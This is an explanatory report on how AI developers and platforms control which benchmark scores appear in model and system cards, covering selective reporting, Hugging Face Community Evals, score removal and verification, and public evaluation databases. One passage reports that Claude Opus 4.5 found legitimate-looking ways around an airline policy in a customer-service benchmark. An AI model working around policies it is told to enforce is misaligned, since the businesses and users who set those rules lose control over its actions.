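# Control over which evaluation results appear in AI model documentation

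## Model cards, system cards and who fills them in

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with an AI model, describing the model's purpose, limits and test scores. Most of the scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let readers compare models. Large AI companies now publish a much longer document, called a system card, when they release a new model. The company that developed the model often decides which scores to include in either document, which to leave out and which to remove later.

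### From the model card to the system card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). Commercial models, including some for face recognition, had turned out to fail more often for some groups of people than for others, and the failures had been discovered only after the models were in use. To address this, the paper proposed a record of one to two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance might vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Results were to be broken down by group. One of the paper's two sample cards covered a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its breakdown showed that when the model marked an older man as smiling, it was wrong far more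 often than for other groups, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

The template includes a prompt for developers to explain why they chose their metrics, but none for disclosing results they obtained and left out. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards well enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommended outside audits as a complement.

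The format spread anyway. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, built cards into its site and now shows each card on the model's page. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub*, the scores on a card often come from the model's author, unlike those on a leaderboard. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the site in January 2026 and found a card for 498 of them. The contents of the cards varied a great deal by developer. A model's popularity explained less than one percent of the variation in how many safety and governance terms its card included.

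System cards began as a way to document products that combine several models. Meta published its first in February 2022, for the ranking of posts on Instagram, and explained in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) that a card for any one model does not describe what the whole product does. OpenAI adopted the name a year later for a document appended to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It cited both model cards and system cards as inspirations, and covered use policies, access controls and monitoring as well as the model itself. More than 50 outside experts had helped to probe GPT-4 for risks. OpenAI warned that the examples in the card were "cherry picked" to illustrate particular safety concerns.

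These documents grew largely because of safety testing. The 2018 template has a heading for ethical considerations, but *EvalCards* (2025) points out that it has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments. A system card today is mostly a report on capability and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas, including cybersecurity and model welfare. Its predecessor for Claude Fable 5 was 319 pages long, by one reviewer's count in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*.

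Many developers say they follow Mitchell and colleagues, according to *AI System Disclosures* by the US government agency NTIA. But *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared recent documents from Google, xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic and found major differences in scope, depth, structure and emphasis.

### Five powers over one score

Five decisions determine which evaluation results appear in a model's documentation: which benchmark to use, what settings to run it with, whether to publish the result, where readers will see it, and whether to remove or annotate it later. One company can make all five decisions, but they can also be split among different parties.

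ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which a model sees two or three pairs of grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. The ARC Prize Foundation designs the puzzles and keeps some of them unpublished. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 contains a chart of scores that the Foundation reported on a semi-private set. Anthropic decided to include ARC-AGI in the card and chose the page it would appear on. Anthropic also replaced the chart on November 24, 2025. The first version had shown scores on the public test puzzles, and the company had trained the model on a data mix that drew on those puzzles.

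An outsider who controls a test can also refuse to run it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. The Foundation would not expose its private puzzles on those terms, so it declined to run its verified test, as the newsletter The Batch reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

A *first-party evaluation* is a test that the model's own developer runs. Most of the results in the Opus 4.5 card are first-party, and Anthropic labelled the exceptions. A *third-party evaluation* is a test that anyone else runs, with or without the developer's cooperation. For example, SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and reported in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best performers refuse over 90%.

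Evaluation settings can change a score more than most readers would expect. Anthropic's safety filters intercepted some science questions put to Claude Fable 5, and either the model refused to answer or a weaker model answered instead. The outside tester Vals AI therefore published two scores, both correct, on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when the weaker model's answers were included, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals were counted as failures.

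Developers make smaller choices of this sort in their own tables. Anthropic's summary table for Opus 4.5 mostly uses one standard setting, in which the model may reason for up to 64,000 tokens (fragments of words) before it answers. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, the table gives the 80.9% scored without extended reasoning instead of the 80.6% scored with it. For Terminal-Bench, it gives 59.3%, from a run with double the reasoning allowance, instead of the 57.8% scored under the standard setting. Both departures slightly favour the model, and Anthropic disclosed them in footnotes. Outsiders often cannot repeat such runs. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that several of the strongest scores in that card depended on internal test frameworks, large computing budgets or configurations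 that the public cannot use. It found similar practices across the industry.

Two arrangements govern whether a result appears. Under *opt-in reporting*, a result appears only if the developer agrees to show it. The ARC-AGI scores, for instance, are in the Opus 4.5 card because Anthropic chose to include them. Under *public-by-default reporting*, a result appears unless someone with the power to remove it does. On Hugging Face, anyone can post a score to a model page, and the model's author can take it down. Both arrangements can apply to the same model, since an outside tester may publish a result that the developer's card omits. A decision not to publish also affects other companies' documents. For example, Anthropic took most of the rival figures in its Fable 5.1 card from the rivals' own published results or from public leaderboards.

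Developers can also influence what readers see, less noticeably, through where they put results and how prominently they present them. In five consecutive system cards before Opus 4.5's, Anthropic included no dedicated section on capability tests and left those scores to the blog posts that announced the models. Someone who read only the cards would have missed most of them. Simula's researchers objected that the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card did report that some safety results had worsened, but "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

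The last power comes in two forms. A *right of removal* is the power to take a published result off a page or leaderboard. OpenAI used it when it deleted a metrics comparison chart from its own *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, "to reduce confusion". A *right of reply* is the power to attach an objection to a result without removing it. For example, a developer who thinks that an outside tester used the wrong settings could post a note beside the score. Readers can then weigh the score against the objection, which they can't do after a removal unless the publisher keeps a record of changes. OpenAI's card and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview both include such a record. Only Anthropic could change how the findings of Eleos AI Research, an outside group, appeared in its card, and its log includes a correction to those findings to match the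 latest version of Eleos's report.

### How true numbers mislead

Suppose a developer tests a new model on ten benchmarks, each scored from 0 to 100. The model scores 91, 88, 86, 84, 72, 70, 66, 61, 55 and 47, an average of 72. A rival model scores 75 on every benchmark. The developer publishes its model's four best scores next to the rival's scores on the same benchmarks.

Every published number is accurate, but readers see only the four tests on which the model beats its rival, where it averages 87.25. Over all ten tests, the model loses six times and averages three points less than its rival.

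This is *selective reporting*: publishing some results and omitting others depending on what they were. The bias comes from that dependence, not from the small number of results. If the developer had picked four benchmarks at random before running any of them, the published average might have been too high or too low, but its expected value would have been 72. Choosing the four highest scores afterward always pushes the average up. Readers cannot correct for this if they do not know that the other six tests exist. If they knew that, and that the published scores were the best four, they could work out that no missing score exceeds 84 and that the full average lies between 34.9 and 85.3. The same bias arises with a single benchmark when a developer tests many versions of a model and publishes the best score.

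Low scores on tests of dangerous abilities make a model look safer, so developers are tempted to report low results rather than high ones. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, describes how some reports include only results from models with their safeguards on. Such results make a model look less dangerous than it would be if users got around the safeguards. OpenAI avoided this in the GPT-4 card by often describing an early version of the model with minimal safety measures. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic included the scores of every snapshot it tested during training, and for many danger tests it reported the highest one, which makes the estimate of danger more cautious, although the same method would inflate a claim about quality.

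Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Audit Cards* that even technically rigorous tests can be "actively misleading" if developers report them selectively, and that developers have a stake in favourable results. It is harder to establish how often selective reporting happens. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared estimates of model ability from benchmarks that leading companies report with estimates from benchmarks that they do not, and found no statistically significant evidence of strategic reporting. This is limited reassurance. The comparison counted a benchmark as reported if any leading company had ever published a score on it, so it would probably miss a company that reports a benchmark for one model but not for the next.

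### Good reasons to leave a result out

Some results should not be published because something went wrong in the run. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical tests, because it had misconfigured the first runs. On Terminal-Bench, Anthropic found that the machines running the tests were short of memory, which made up to 13% of results unreliable. Scores from those runs would have partly reflected the memory shortage. Anthropic raised the memory limits for every model it tested, which cut such errors to below 1%.

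The benchmark may be at fault. In the airline section of τ²-bench, a test of customer service, the scoring rule required models to refuse certain changes to bookings. Opus 4.5 found legitimate-looking ways around the airline's policy and lost marks for them. Anthropic wrote a corrected version, sent it to the benchmark's creators, and advised against using the original to compare models. It reported the airline scores in a footnote instead of a row in the summary table, and gave a fuller account later in the card.

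Meta warned in 2022 that publishing too much detail in a system card could help malicious people reverse-engineer or attack a system. Staufer and colleagues regard redaction as a simple and well-established way to protect sensitive information, and a redaction at least shows readers that something has been removed. Trade secrets are another reason to withhold information, and Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card should not force anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques. This reason applies more to methods than to scores, since a percentage on a public benchmark reveals very little about how a company trained its model.

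Developers may also omit a result because the test is no longer relevant. OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection (attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads) from the GPT-6 Astra card because recent models had saturated them, scoring so close to the maximum that the tests no longer distinguished one model from another.

A developer could use any of these reasons to hide an unwelcome score, and readers can rarely tell. It matters whether the developer would have given the same reason for a good score, since a company has little cause to look for faults in a benchmark that its model has just topped. The correction to the airline test raised Opus 4.5's score by 17.7 points and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5's by only 7.4, which fits Anthropic's account of the loopholes but also shows how much a developer can gain by looking for faults. One safeguard is to apply the same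 correction to competitors' models. When Anthropic changed the grading instructions for BrowseComp-Plus, a web-search benchmark, it also regraded GPT-5's answers, and GPT-5's score rose from 70.12% to 72.89%, level with the best result for Opus 4.5. Another safeguard is to name the tests that were left out. OpenAI listed both of the prompt-injection tests it had dropped, so anyone who doubts that they were saturated can look up the scores in its earlier cards.

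## Hugging Face: anyone can post a score and the model's author can remove it

A company that writes its own system card can leave out a bad score without telling anyone. Community Evals, a feature Hugging Face launched on February 4, 2026, lets other people post that score on the company's model page, though the company can remove it.

Hugging Face complained in its launch announcement, *Community Evals* (2026), that papers, model cards and evaluation platforms reported different scores for the same models. It hoped the feature would show who had evaluated what, how and when. It did not expect the feature to stop developers from training on test questions or to make saturated benchmarks useful again.

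### From the benchmark's file to the leaderboard

Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository, a folder of files whose changes the version-control software Git records. Benchmarks have repositories too, and Community Evals connects them to model repositories through small text files.

The maintainers of a benchmark first add a file named eval.yaml to its repository. The file names the benchmark, lists its tasks, each of which gets its own leaderboard, and can also set out how to run the test. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, the documentation for the feature, includes a sample file for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of subjects. In the sample, the model is told to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence level, and OpenAI's o3-mini is the grader. Hugging Face checks the file when the maintainers upload it, and they must also ask the company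 to put the benchmark on an approved list. Hugging Face therefore decides which benchmarks get official leaderboards, and it began with a shortlist of four.

Contributors add scores to a folder named .eval_results in the model's repository. Each score file must include the benchmark, the task and the value. Contributors may add the date, a link to the source, a note on the settings (for example, whether the model could use tools) and a verification token. The file has no field for the score's unit, and Hugging Face's own examples include an HLE score of 20.90 and a GPQA score of 0.412.

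A model's author can add a score file directly. Anyone else has to open a *pull request*, a publicly visible proposal to change a repository, which the owner can accept ("merge") or close. A proposed change normally has no effect until the owner merges it, but a proposed score on Hugging Face appears on the model page with a "community" badge while the request is open. It is also included in the benchmark's leaderboard, and it stays up if the author never responds.

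Some model authors are slow to respond to proposed scores. In one early case, a Hugging Face employee, burtenshaw, proposed a score for an LG AI Research model in *Add HLE evaluation result*. Someone from LG apologised for the delay in replying, approved of the addition and asked whether to add the other benchmark results too. Under the new rules, the score could appear before LG replied.

The "community" badge marks scores submitted through a pull request, but readers could easily mistake it for a sign of independent testing. In the pull request *Add evaluation results for HLE, MMLU-Pro*, another employee, SaylorTwift, proposed three scores for a model by the Chinese developer Qwen: 87.8 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 28.7 on HLE, or 48.3 with tools. These scores qualified for the badge even though they were Qwen's own published figures, which a program had copied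 from the model card.

The badge also disappears when the owner merges the request, as happened after burtenshaw proposed a score for another model in *Add GPQA evaluation result*. Because the badge shows whether the owner has accepted the file and not who ran the test, an outsider's merged score looks like any other in the repository unless the file links to its source.

A posted score doesn't show that anyone ran a test. In *eval*, a user named terry-u submitted a GPQA Diamond score of 0.01, explained that it was a placeholder, "not a measured eval", and then merged it. Hugging Face wants reported scores to follow the benchmark's task definition, but no automatic check kept this one out of the repository. A plausible invented score without such an explanation would be much harder to catch.

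### Older systems needed the owner's consent

Before Community Evals, structured scores were stored in the model card. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, authors could list results in a metadata block called model-index at the top of the card's file. Hugging Face based the format on one from Papers with Code, a site that collected published results, so that results could also feed into that site's leaderboards. The block could include third-party results. Hugging Face's example credits the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face ran, for the model Yi-34B's score of 64.59 on ARC, a science test unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. But the block was part of the owner's file, so the owner had to write the entry or merge someone else's.

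Hugging Face's *Announcing Evaluation on the Hub* (2022) introduced a tool that let anyone choose a dataset, a metric and some models, and start a test without writing code. The company worried that self-reported scores might suffer from bugs, small differences in implementation, "or worse". When the test finished, the tool opened a pull request with the results on each model's card. Hugging Face also tested hundreds of models itself and sent the results to their owners the same way.

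A model's owner no longer had to be involved in running the test, but still had to approve displaying the score. In *Add evaluation results on the raw config and test split of phpthinh/exampleem*, Hugging Face's bot, autoevaluator, asked one model's owner to accept its request "to see the results displayed on the Hub leaderboard". A user named TimeRobber closed the request instead.

Under the old system, an owner could also keep a score off a model card by ignoring the request to add it. On Hugging Face, a request to add evaluation results to the page for a version of the model WizardLM had been open for eight months. It came from leaderboard-pr-bot, a program that copied scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard to model cards. Under Community Evals, a score stays on the model's page while the request is unanswered.

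Model authors also had some control over the Open LLM Leaderboard. In *Delete broken model result and re-submit*, Dampfinchen asked for the removal of a faulty entry for someone else's model, but a Hugging Face employee refused because only a model's author could request that. In *Request to delete a wrong precision model*, HanNayeoniee, a model author, had submitted one model twice, with its numbers stored at different precisions. HanNayeoniee asked to keep "only the right, higher result", and staff deleted the other. The first submission may well have been a mistake, but the deletion also hid from readers how much the score depended on precision. Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard, according to its *OpenEvals*.

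### Who can take a score down

A model's author can remove a community score by closing the pull request that contains it. Hugging Face suggests this for disputed scores, but it does not define a dispute or require the author to give a reason or show that the score is wrong. The launch announcement said that authors would also be able to hide results, but it did not explain how.

Benchmark maintainers have a newer and in some ways stronger power. According to the documentation as of early December 2026, they can hide any model from their leaderboard, "for instance if they dispute its reported results". The model disappears from the public ranking for all of the benchmark's tasks, and the models below it move up. The benchmark's results on the model page are also hidden from the public, including any that the model's author posted. Maintainers can undo this from a menu of hidden models. Hugging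 Face's *Evaluation Results* did not include this rule in March 2026 or in June.

A model's author can remove a score that an outsider posted for that model on any benchmark, but cannot remove scores from a rival's page. A benchmark's maintainer can hide any model, but only on that benchmark. The maintainer cannot hide individual scores, so hiding a model because of one suspicious result also hides all its other results on that benchmark.

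Leaderboards hide some scores by default, even though nobody has removed them. The default view shows only base models, not models adapted from other models. Maintainers can change this setting, and Hugging Face recommends doing so for fields such as robotics, where the default would exclude most of the relevant submissions.

Owners can also prevent community scores from being posted. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, an owner can disable all discussions and pull requests. That document does not mention Community Evals, but outsiders can only submit a score through a pull request, so the setting almost certainly blocks new ones. It is less clear what happens to community scores already on the model's page.

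### What remains after a request closes

Closing a request takes the score off the model page but does not delete the request. Anyone can still read it, along with any reason the owner gave, through the repository's Community tab, which lists discussions and pull requests and links to the closed ones. In a request titled *Adding Evaluation Results*, leaderboard-pr-bot proposed scores for a model, and the owner closed the request because the model was "an embedding model not a text generation model". Embedding models turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, so a ranking of text generators did not suit the model.

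Researchers can use a program to study removals instead of opening these pages one by one. Hugging Face's *Interact with Discussions and Pull Requests* explains how to list a repository's closed requests and retrieve the proposed changes, comments and status changes. A survey of all the community scores that authors have removed therefore looks feasible, at least for repositories that still allow pull requests.

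Hugging Face also promised at launch that Git would preserve a history of when people added and changed scores. Scores that the model's author posts or merges enter the repository's main history, and earlier versions stay there after an edit. A community score that the author rejects never enters that history, so someone who checks only there would see no sign that anyone had submitted it. Hugging Face's *Pull requests and Discussions* explains that Git keeps each proposal under a separate reference, which a normal download of the repository does not include.

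Repository owners and others with write access can also lock a discussion thread, which stops new comments but leaves the old ones visible. They can edit other people's comments, although a link then shows the earlier wording, or permanently hide a comment so that nobody can read it. An owner who closed a request could therefore hide the outsider's explanation of how the test worked. The proposed score file is a separate part of the request, and Hugging Face describes no similar way to hide it.

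If the owner disables pull requests, the closed ones presumably disappear from public view with the rest of the Community tab. Hugging Face keeps them, and they reappear if the owner turns pull requests back on.

### An example of a dispute

Suppose a developer releases a model and reports 60% on GPQA Diamond. An outsider runs the same test, gets 52% and opens a pull request with this file:

```yaml
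- dataset:
    id: Idavidrein/gpqa
    task_id: gpqa_diamond
  value: 52.0
  notes: "one attempt per question, no tools"
```

The developer thinks the outsider used poor settings and closes the request. Later, the maintainers of GPQA decide they don't trust the developer's figure either and hide the model. A reader would see the following at each stage.

| Stage | Model page | GPQA leaderboard | Community tab |
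|---|---|---|---|
| The developer posts 60% | 60% | The model, with 60% | No request |
| The outsider opens the request | 60%, and 52% with a "community" badge | Both scores feed in | An open request with the file and any comments |
| The developer closes the request | 60% | The model, with 60% | The request, among the closed ones |
| The maintainers hide the model | No GPQA score | No entry, and lower models move up | The request, still among the closed ones |

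The page is most informative while the request is open, because a reader can see that two people got different results and can check the notes for a possible explanation. For example, the developer may have let the model answer each question many times and taken the most common answer. Both scores could then be correct, and a reader who planned to ask each question only once would care more about the 52%.

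Hugging Face collects both scores, but its documentation does not explain which one determines the model's rank on the leaderboard. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* presents a converter that submits scores from an outside database and flags such a pair as a conflict before posting anything.

Once the developer closes the request, the model page looks as it did before the outsider ran the test, with no sign that anyone disputed the 60%. The evidence is still in the closed request, but most people choosing a model probably won't suspect it exists or routinely check closed requests.

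The developer could instead have merged the request, which would have kept the 52% but removed its badge. It could also have left the request open and explained its objection in the comments. This would have been close to a right of reply, but the objection would have appeared in the discussion thread rather than beside the score.

The outsider can submit the score again, since the documentation sets no limit on attempts, but the developer can close every new request or disable pull requests permanently.

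### The verified badge

Hugging Face has a second badge, "verified", which could settle some of these disputes. Hugging Face gives a score this badge if the score's file contains a valid verifyToken, which is cryptographic proof that the evaluation ran on HF Jobs with Inspect AI. HF Jobs runs code on Hugging Face's machines, and Inspect AI is an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

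Verification goes back to the 2022 tool, whose results could also carry a `verifyToken`. The owner's consent mattered there too. In *Add verifyToken field to verify evaluation results*, autoevaluator asked an owner to accept a new request so that the model's scores would "remain listed as verified".

Hugging Face awards the "verified" badge based on where a test ran and with what software. A third party does not have to start the run, so a developer could presumably verify its own score, even though *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* defines the "verified" field as showing whether someone has "independently verified" a result. The developer could also run the test five times and submit only the best result with its token, so a selectively reported score could carry the badge.

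The badge does not protect a score from removal either. Hugging Face lets authors close requests and makes no exception for verified results, so the developer in the GPQA example could have removed the 52% score even if the outsider had verified it. Removal would look worse in that case, because anyone who found the closed request would also find the proof.

Some benchmarks may not be able to use the badge, because each benchmark can support only one testing framework and it doesn't have to be Inspect AI. For example, Hugging Face's sample file for AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, lists a framework called math-arena. A test run under math-arena would not meet the published condition for the badge.

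### An audit finds no verified scores

In October 2026, nobody on Hugging Face's official leaderboards seemed to be using verification. VIDRAFT (2026), a Korean AI startup that enters models on the leaderboards under the name FINAL-Bench, audited them on October 22 and published its findings on the developer site dev.to. It found 49 official benchmarks, 44 of which had scores on their leaderboards, and downloaded all 1,108 rows, which covered models from 102 organisations. None of the rows, including the 44 in first place, had verified status. *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* (Blanco, 2026) summarises the audit.

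VIDRAFT had its own interest in leaderboards. It held first place on 11 of the 44, and in August it had launched a set for AI models that predict the properties of drugs. But its main finding applied to VIDRAFT as well, since its 11 winning scores were also unverified. The count is easy to check because anyone can download the leaderboards from Hugging Face, and each row shows whether the score is verified, where it came from and any notes the contributor left.

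Unverified scores may still be correct. Many may be copies of numbers that developers had already published, like the ones SaylorTwift's program took from Qwen's card. A copied number cannot come with a token, because getting one requires running the whole test again on Hugging Face's machines. Contributors have little reason to do that while unverified scores appear on the same leaderboards.

Without verification, readers have to rely on the source links and notes, which the audit found patchy. Of the 44 top scores, 28 had notes on matters such as sample size or how the contributor had combined several answers. All 11 of VIDRAFT's scores had notes, compared with 17 of the other 33. This comparison makes VIDRAFT look better than it should, and a note is only the contributor's own description of the test. The source links for seven of VIDRAFT's scores led to its own model cards and the other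 four led to pages about the benchmarks, and none of this identifies who ran the tests.

One of VIDRAFT's own results shows how much notes can matter. Its model scored 100 on AIME 2026 under maj@16, a method in which the model answers each question 16 times and the most common answer counts. Its average accuracy over single answers was 98.75. The best rival scored 97.70, so VIDRAFT led by 2.30 points with its maj@16 score. If the rival's score was an average over single answers, a like-for-like comparison would cut the lead to 1.05 points.

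Other leads were too small to mean much. VIDRAFT led by less than half a point on four of its 11 leaderboards, including MDPBench, where it led by only 0.05 points. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, it scored 88.12 and the runner-up, MiniMax-M2.1, scored 88.00. With that many questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.30 points, and the difference between them has one of about 0.42. The 95% confidence interval for VIDRAFT's 0.12-point lead therefore runs from about −0.70 to 0.94, so either model could be better. Comparing the models' answers question by question might give a more precise result, but the leaderboard has only their total scores.

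When leads are this small, removing a score can decide which model ranks first. If an outsider tested VIDRAFT's model on MMLU-Pro and got 87.9, that score would be well within the margin of error of the official one but below the runner-up's. VIDRAFT, like any developer in that position, could remove the score by closing the request.

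## Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards: public records the developer does not control

A developer can take an outsider's score off its Hugging Face page by closing a pull request, but it cannot delete the same score from Every Eval Ever, a public database of test results that launched in February 2026. The database is a project of the EvalEval Coalition, which has more than 500 members, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*. The coalition also runs Evaluation Cards, a website that combines these results with information about models and benchmarks and shows readers what is missing. (It is separate from the EvalCards template of 2025.)

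Anyone can submit results to the database, and a small group of core maintainers decides whether to accept them. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held more than 200,000 results in May 2026, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. About 71% of the test runs came from alphaXiv, a site built around research papers, so the database mostly collects already published results. Repeating all the tests could cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

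The project is not independent of the industry, since Hugging Face hosts the database and employees of Hugging Face, IBM and Meta helped write the paper. But its rules give developers no special power over results for their own models.

### What a record contains

Suppose the outsider in the earlier GPQA Diamond example also sent the 52% score to Every Eval Ever. A simplified version of the record might look like this:

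```json
{
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
  },
  "model_info": {
    "id": "developer/model",
    "inference_platform": "openrouter"
  },
  "eval_library": {"name": "inspect_ai"},
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "gpqa_diamond",
    "metric_config": {"lower_is_better": false},
    "score_details": {"score": 52.0},
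    "generation_config": {
      "generation_args": {"temperature": 0, "max_tokens": 4000}
    }
  }]
}
```

The source type shows that the contributor ran the test. For a number copied from a paper or leaderboard, it would be "documentation". The next line gives the tester's relationship to the developer. Contributors fill this in themselves, so it can be wrong.

The record also names the service that hosted the model and the software that ran the test, since either can change the score. Temperature controls how random the model's answers are, and max_tokens limits their length. Readers can use the metric settings to interpret the score. For example, 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on most coding tests.

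Contributors can attach a second file with every question, answer and mark, which readers can use to find causes of score differences that the totals don't show. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, Stanford University's testing framework, and compared their results with the official ones question by question. On one reasoning test, the official answers from a model called Pythia were blank and scored zero. In the rerun, Pythia gave answers and scored slightly above zero. On another benchmark, the two runs used different questions even though both followed the same HELM recipe.

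Most records contain much less detail. For example, 98% of the entries do not identify the service that hosted the model. The maintainers accept incomplete records because strict requirements would exclude most existing results. An automatic check confirms that a record has the right format, but it does not verify that anyone ran the test.

### LLaMA 65B's two scores

LLaMA 65B, which Meta released in 2023, has scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The scores differ because the test was run with different software. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes three programs that run MMLU: a testing framework from the research group EleutherAI, the original code from the benchmark's creators at UC Berkeley, and HELM. Meta's team had adapted the original code, and the EleutherAI framework produced the 48.8.

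Such a program needs a rule for what counts as the model's answer. It can take whichever of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability, or it can compare the probabilities of the four answers written out in full. Suppose the correct answer is B, and a model assigns the highest probability to the letter B but to the full text of answer C. The model is marked correct under the first rule and incorrect under the second. Analytics India Magazine reported that the choice of program also changed the models' ranking.

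Batzner and colleagues attribute the higher score, 63.7, to HELM, while Analytics India Magazine attributes it to the original Berkeley code. If whoever first published the score had attached a record like the one above, readers could tell which attribution is correct.

Every Eval Ever keeps both scores as valid records and lists the software for each. If someone submitted a third score without naming the software, the automatic check would issue a warning, but the maintainers would still accept the record. Researchers who need to know the software could filter out that record.

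The same model outputs can produce different scores. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. To calculate it, a program adds up the model's prediction losses over the text, divides the total by the number of tokens or words, depending on the program, and raises e to the power of the result. For Llama-2-7B, the same total loss gives a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. A reader who saw both scores labeled only "perplexity" might think one of the testers had made a mistake.

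### Disputed results stay in the database

Once the maintainers accept a record, nobody can change its contents. To correct an error, a contributor adds a new record, and the maintainers link the old one to it. If the source data was faulty, the maintainers mark the record as retracted and give a reason, but do not delete it. Researchers who used the old number can still find it.

Batzner and colleagues describe a hypothetical dispute. Someone copies an AI agent's score from a public leaderboard, and the agent's developers object that the leaderboard used outdated test software. The maintainers would keep the score, mark it as disputed, link to the discussion and invite the developers to submit a new result. They would not decide which of two valid runs was correct.

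Developers could thus reply to a result but not remove it. The maintainers had not yet handled any disputes when the paper came out in June 2026, so it is unclear how well the procedure would work against a determined company. The "disputed" mark goes in a field for miscellaneous details, where someone who downloads only the scores could easily miss it.

### Sending results to Hugging Face

Few people choosing a model will search a research database, so the EvalEval Coalition built a converter that turns its records into score files for Hugging Face's model pages. It handles four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems). Each score links to the full record.

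Before posting anything, the converter looks for existing scores in the model's main files and open pull requests. It gives each new score one of four labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| already_present | The same score is already there |
| score_conflict | A different score is there for the same benchmark and task |
| missing_hf_model | Hugging Face has no page for the model |
| ready | The contributor can post the score |

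The contributor reviews the results and has to type "OPEN PRS" before the converter opens any pull requests.

A pair of scores like LLaMA 65B's would count as a score_conflict on any of the four benchmarks, because the converter compares the benchmark and task but not the settings. Both scores may therefore be correct, and the contributor has to compare the settings to find out why they differ.

If the developer closes the pull request, the model page loses both the score and the link to the record. The converter does not check closed requests, so a fresh run would presumably label the removed score "ready", and the contributor could post it again.

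Organisations that submit data through their own Hugging Face accounts get a "verified" checkmark on the coalition's site. Unlike Hugging Face's badge of the same name, the checkmark confirms only who submitted the data.

### How Evaluation Cards shows the results

Different sources use different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Evaluation Cards matches these names to group the results. It also separates results that share a label but measure different things. For example, a reader can trace a GPT-5 score on "MATH" to a particular version of the test, a section of that version, and a scoring rule.

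When a developer and an outsider have both tested a model on the same benchmark, the site shows the results side by side and labels who produced each. It does not average them or estimate missing scores. Developers can report errors, and the coalition keeps a record of corrections.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of June 4, 2026, the site's page for GPT-5 had 213 results from 19 organisations, and that only 27 of those results were first-party. Three organisations had reported scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and these ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

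The site also shows whether a result comes with enough information to repeat the test, how well documented the benchmark is, and whether different scores are comparable. Its default view avoids jargon. For example, if the settings are missing, it shows that "how this model was prompted during testing is not documented".

The site gives no grades, partly because a well-documented test can be a poor one. Reuel and colleagues still worry that developers will present a high documentation score as evidence of a rigorous evaluation.

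### The June 2026 audit

Reuel and colleagues also used the site's data to examine how people report AI test results. The data covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results from 30 organisations. The team used software to check which fields contributors had filled in and to compare scores from different sources, but did not rerun the tests. English-language benchmarks and the most advanced models were overrepresented, so the data was not a random sample of all published results.

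#### Missing settings

The researchers counted each combination of a model, a benchmark and a metric as one score record. Of the 50,461 records, 96.5% lacked at least one basic field that an outsider would need to repeat the test. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For tests of AI agents, the researchers also looked for the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, but no record included either.

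The scores may still be correct, but anyone checking them would have to guess some of the settings. Even the remaining 3.5% may be hard to reproduce, because the audit did not look for details such as the hardware or the random seed, a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable.

Some of the gaps may have arisen when contributors copied the results. If a paper gives the temperature in an appendix and the contributor copies only the table of scores, the database will lack a setting that the paper disclosed.

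The audit compared results from developers (first-party) with results from outsiders (third-party) for the 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark that had both. On average, the first-party results had 0.0% of the basic fields filled in, compared with 16.6% for the third-party results. Because both groups covered the same models and benchmarks, the difference cannot be due to outsiders testing better-documented models.

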